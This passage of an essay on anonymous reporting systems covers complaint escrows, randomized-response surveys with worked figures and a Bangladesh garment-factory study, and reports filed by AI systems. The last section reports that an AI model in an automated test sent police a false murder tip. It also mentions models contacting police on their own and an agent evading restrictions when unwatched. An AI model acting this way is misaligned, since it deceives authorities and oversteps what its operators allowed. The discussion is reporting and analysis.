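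Delay is also more dangerous with AI flaws than with accounts of past misconduct. If the pharmacy chatbot's tester put her report in escrow, the chatbot would keep recommending the adult dose until somebody else noticed. Matching reports is harder too. Two students can identify the same attacker by his telephone number, but two engineers may describe the same failure so differently that no software connects their reports. The engineers would probably need to give a test number or the exact model version.

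A dishonest user could file two complaints to create a match. Anonymous credentials would prevent this by limiting each person to one complaint per subject, though two people could still conspire. A manager could also file a fake complaint about himself to find out whether a real one exists. This is harder if neither complainant learns of a match until a trusted person has spoken to both. But somebody then has to know how to reach them, which brings back some of the need for trust that the design was meant to remove.

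### Garbled answers

A garbled survey asks everybody a sensitive question and deliberately records some of the "no" answers as "yes". Suppose a company asks 1,000 workers whether a manager has harassed them, the true rate is 10%, and the software randomly switches a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes".

| True answer | Workers | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 100 | 100 | 0 |
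| No | 900 | 180 | 720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 720 |

The company sees 280 complaints, or 28%. Only 100 of these are real, so a recorded "yes" has a 36% chance of being true. A worker whose manager confronts her with the record can say that she answered "no" and the computer changed it.

The company can still recover the true rate. The 720 recorded "no" answers are four-fifths of the original ones, so about 900 workers said "no" and about 100 said "yes". In general, if the software switches a share g of the "no" answers and the recorded rate of "yes" answers is R, the true rate is (R − g) ÷ (1 − g). Here that is (0.28 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80, or 10%.

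The estimate is less precise because chance affects how many answers the software switches. In this example, the company would need about 3.5 times as many workers to match the precision of a direct question that everyone answered honestly. More switching protects workers better but makes the estimate less precise. If the software switched half of the "no" answers, a recorded "yes" would be true only 18% of the time.

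In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested the idea at a large garment manufacturer in Bangladesh. The sample was 2,245 workers, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. VoxDev reports that the firm's senior managers wanted to know how common harassment was and to improve their personnel policies. It also cites research finding that people who report violence by a co-worker have lower employment and earnings for at least five years.

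The researchers surveyed the workers by telephone and randomly varied how they asked. They asked some workers directly, while for others the survey automatically recorded a random subset of answers as complaints. They also varied whether responses carried a code for the worker's team and whether the interviewer first tried to build rapport.

| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Reported with garbling | Increase |
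|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.5% | about 5.9% | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | about 6.7% | 271% |
| Threatening behaviour | 9.9% | about 14.4% | 45% |

The garbled rates are calculated from the direct rates and the percentage increases, and they exclude the complaints the survey itself added. The largest increases were for physical and sexual harassment, which workers seldom mentioned when asked directly. The researchers had no independent record of what happened, so some workers may have said "yes" more freely because the answer had no consequences, although an invented complaint would also have brought them no obvious benefit.

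In a later summary of the same study, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues write that neither rapport nor leaving out the team code increased reporting. Workers had answered their own telephones, so they may have assumed that the caller knew who they were even without a team code. Deniability seems to have reassured them more than removing one identifying detail did. Leaving out the code also prevented the researchers from calculating how common harassment was in each team.

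The 2023 version of the paper reports that harassment was widespread, that it was not confined to a small minority of managers, and that victims were often isolated within their teams. That isolation is a problem for escrows, because an isolated victim may wait a long time for a second complaint about the same manager.

A garbled survey can suggest that a team has a problem, but one recorded answer can't justify disciplining anyone. Suppose the software switches a fifth of "no" answers to "yes". If nobody in a team of 20 had complained, it would record 12 or more complaints only about once in 10,000 surveys. In a team of five where nobody had complained, it would record at least one complaint about two times in three. The company also has to ask everyone, including people with nothing to report, because their switched "no" answers conceal the real complaints. And workers have to believe that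 the software switches answers, which they can't check for themselves.

An AI developer could ask its technical staff every few months whether they had seen the company skip a required safety test. A high rate of yes answers would give the board reason to examine the records, and no document would prove that a particular engineer had spoken up. The survey wouldn't let engineers describe what they saw, though, so it could supplement a hotline but not replace one. Survey researchers have used related methods since the 1960s, but no AI company appears to survey its staff in this way.

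### When an AI system files the report

All these designs assume that a person wants to report something. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out, and one page had a tip form.

The tip described seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene and asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, but hadn't told it not to submit forms. The company thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't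 trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among cases of Claude submitting "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have".

The false tip did little damage. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that, according to the website's records, the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police. But Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, 72 days later, and the police learned of it only when the company told them in October. The police had no name or address to trace. They called the delay unacceptable and objected to an AI system presenting an invention as a tip from someone who knew about a killing.

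A compulsory name field might not have stopped the model, which could have invented a name as easily as it invented a sighting. A personhood credential probably would have, unless the model had access to somebody's phone or browser. But police tip lines exist partly for witnesses who are afraid, and some of those witnesses would give up if they had to provide a credential. A spam filter was enough in this case, but it may not catch a tip that a model writes more carefully.

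The most useful name on a report written by an AI system is the operator's. The threat of punishment for false reports can influence the company that runs a model, but it doesn't deter the model in the way it deters a person. The operator's name can easily be missing, though. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces an email from a sender that described itself as an autonomous Claude instance. The sender had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10, under rules that forbade it to borrow its operator's identity or claim to be human. The rules prevented impersonation, but they also left Schneier without anyone to hold responsible. He couldn't easily check that the sender was an AI, since a person could have written the same email.

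AI systems may also have true things to report. For example, an agent working alongside others could notice one of them getting around a restriction when no person is watching. In Anthropic's tests, models tried to contact the police or take other action when asked to do something that might be illegal, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has set up a hotline for AI agents. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two new hotlines where agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents.

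A hotline for agents can't ask for proof of personhood. It could ask for the operator's credential and limit the number of reports per operator, so that a company running 10,000 agents couldn't flood it. The credential needn't reveal the operator's name to everyone who reads the report, and an operator may have good reason to keep its name confidential, since the agent's account could contain customers' data. To check whether the reported misbehaviour took place, staff would still need the logs of what both agents did, which usually only the operators can supply.
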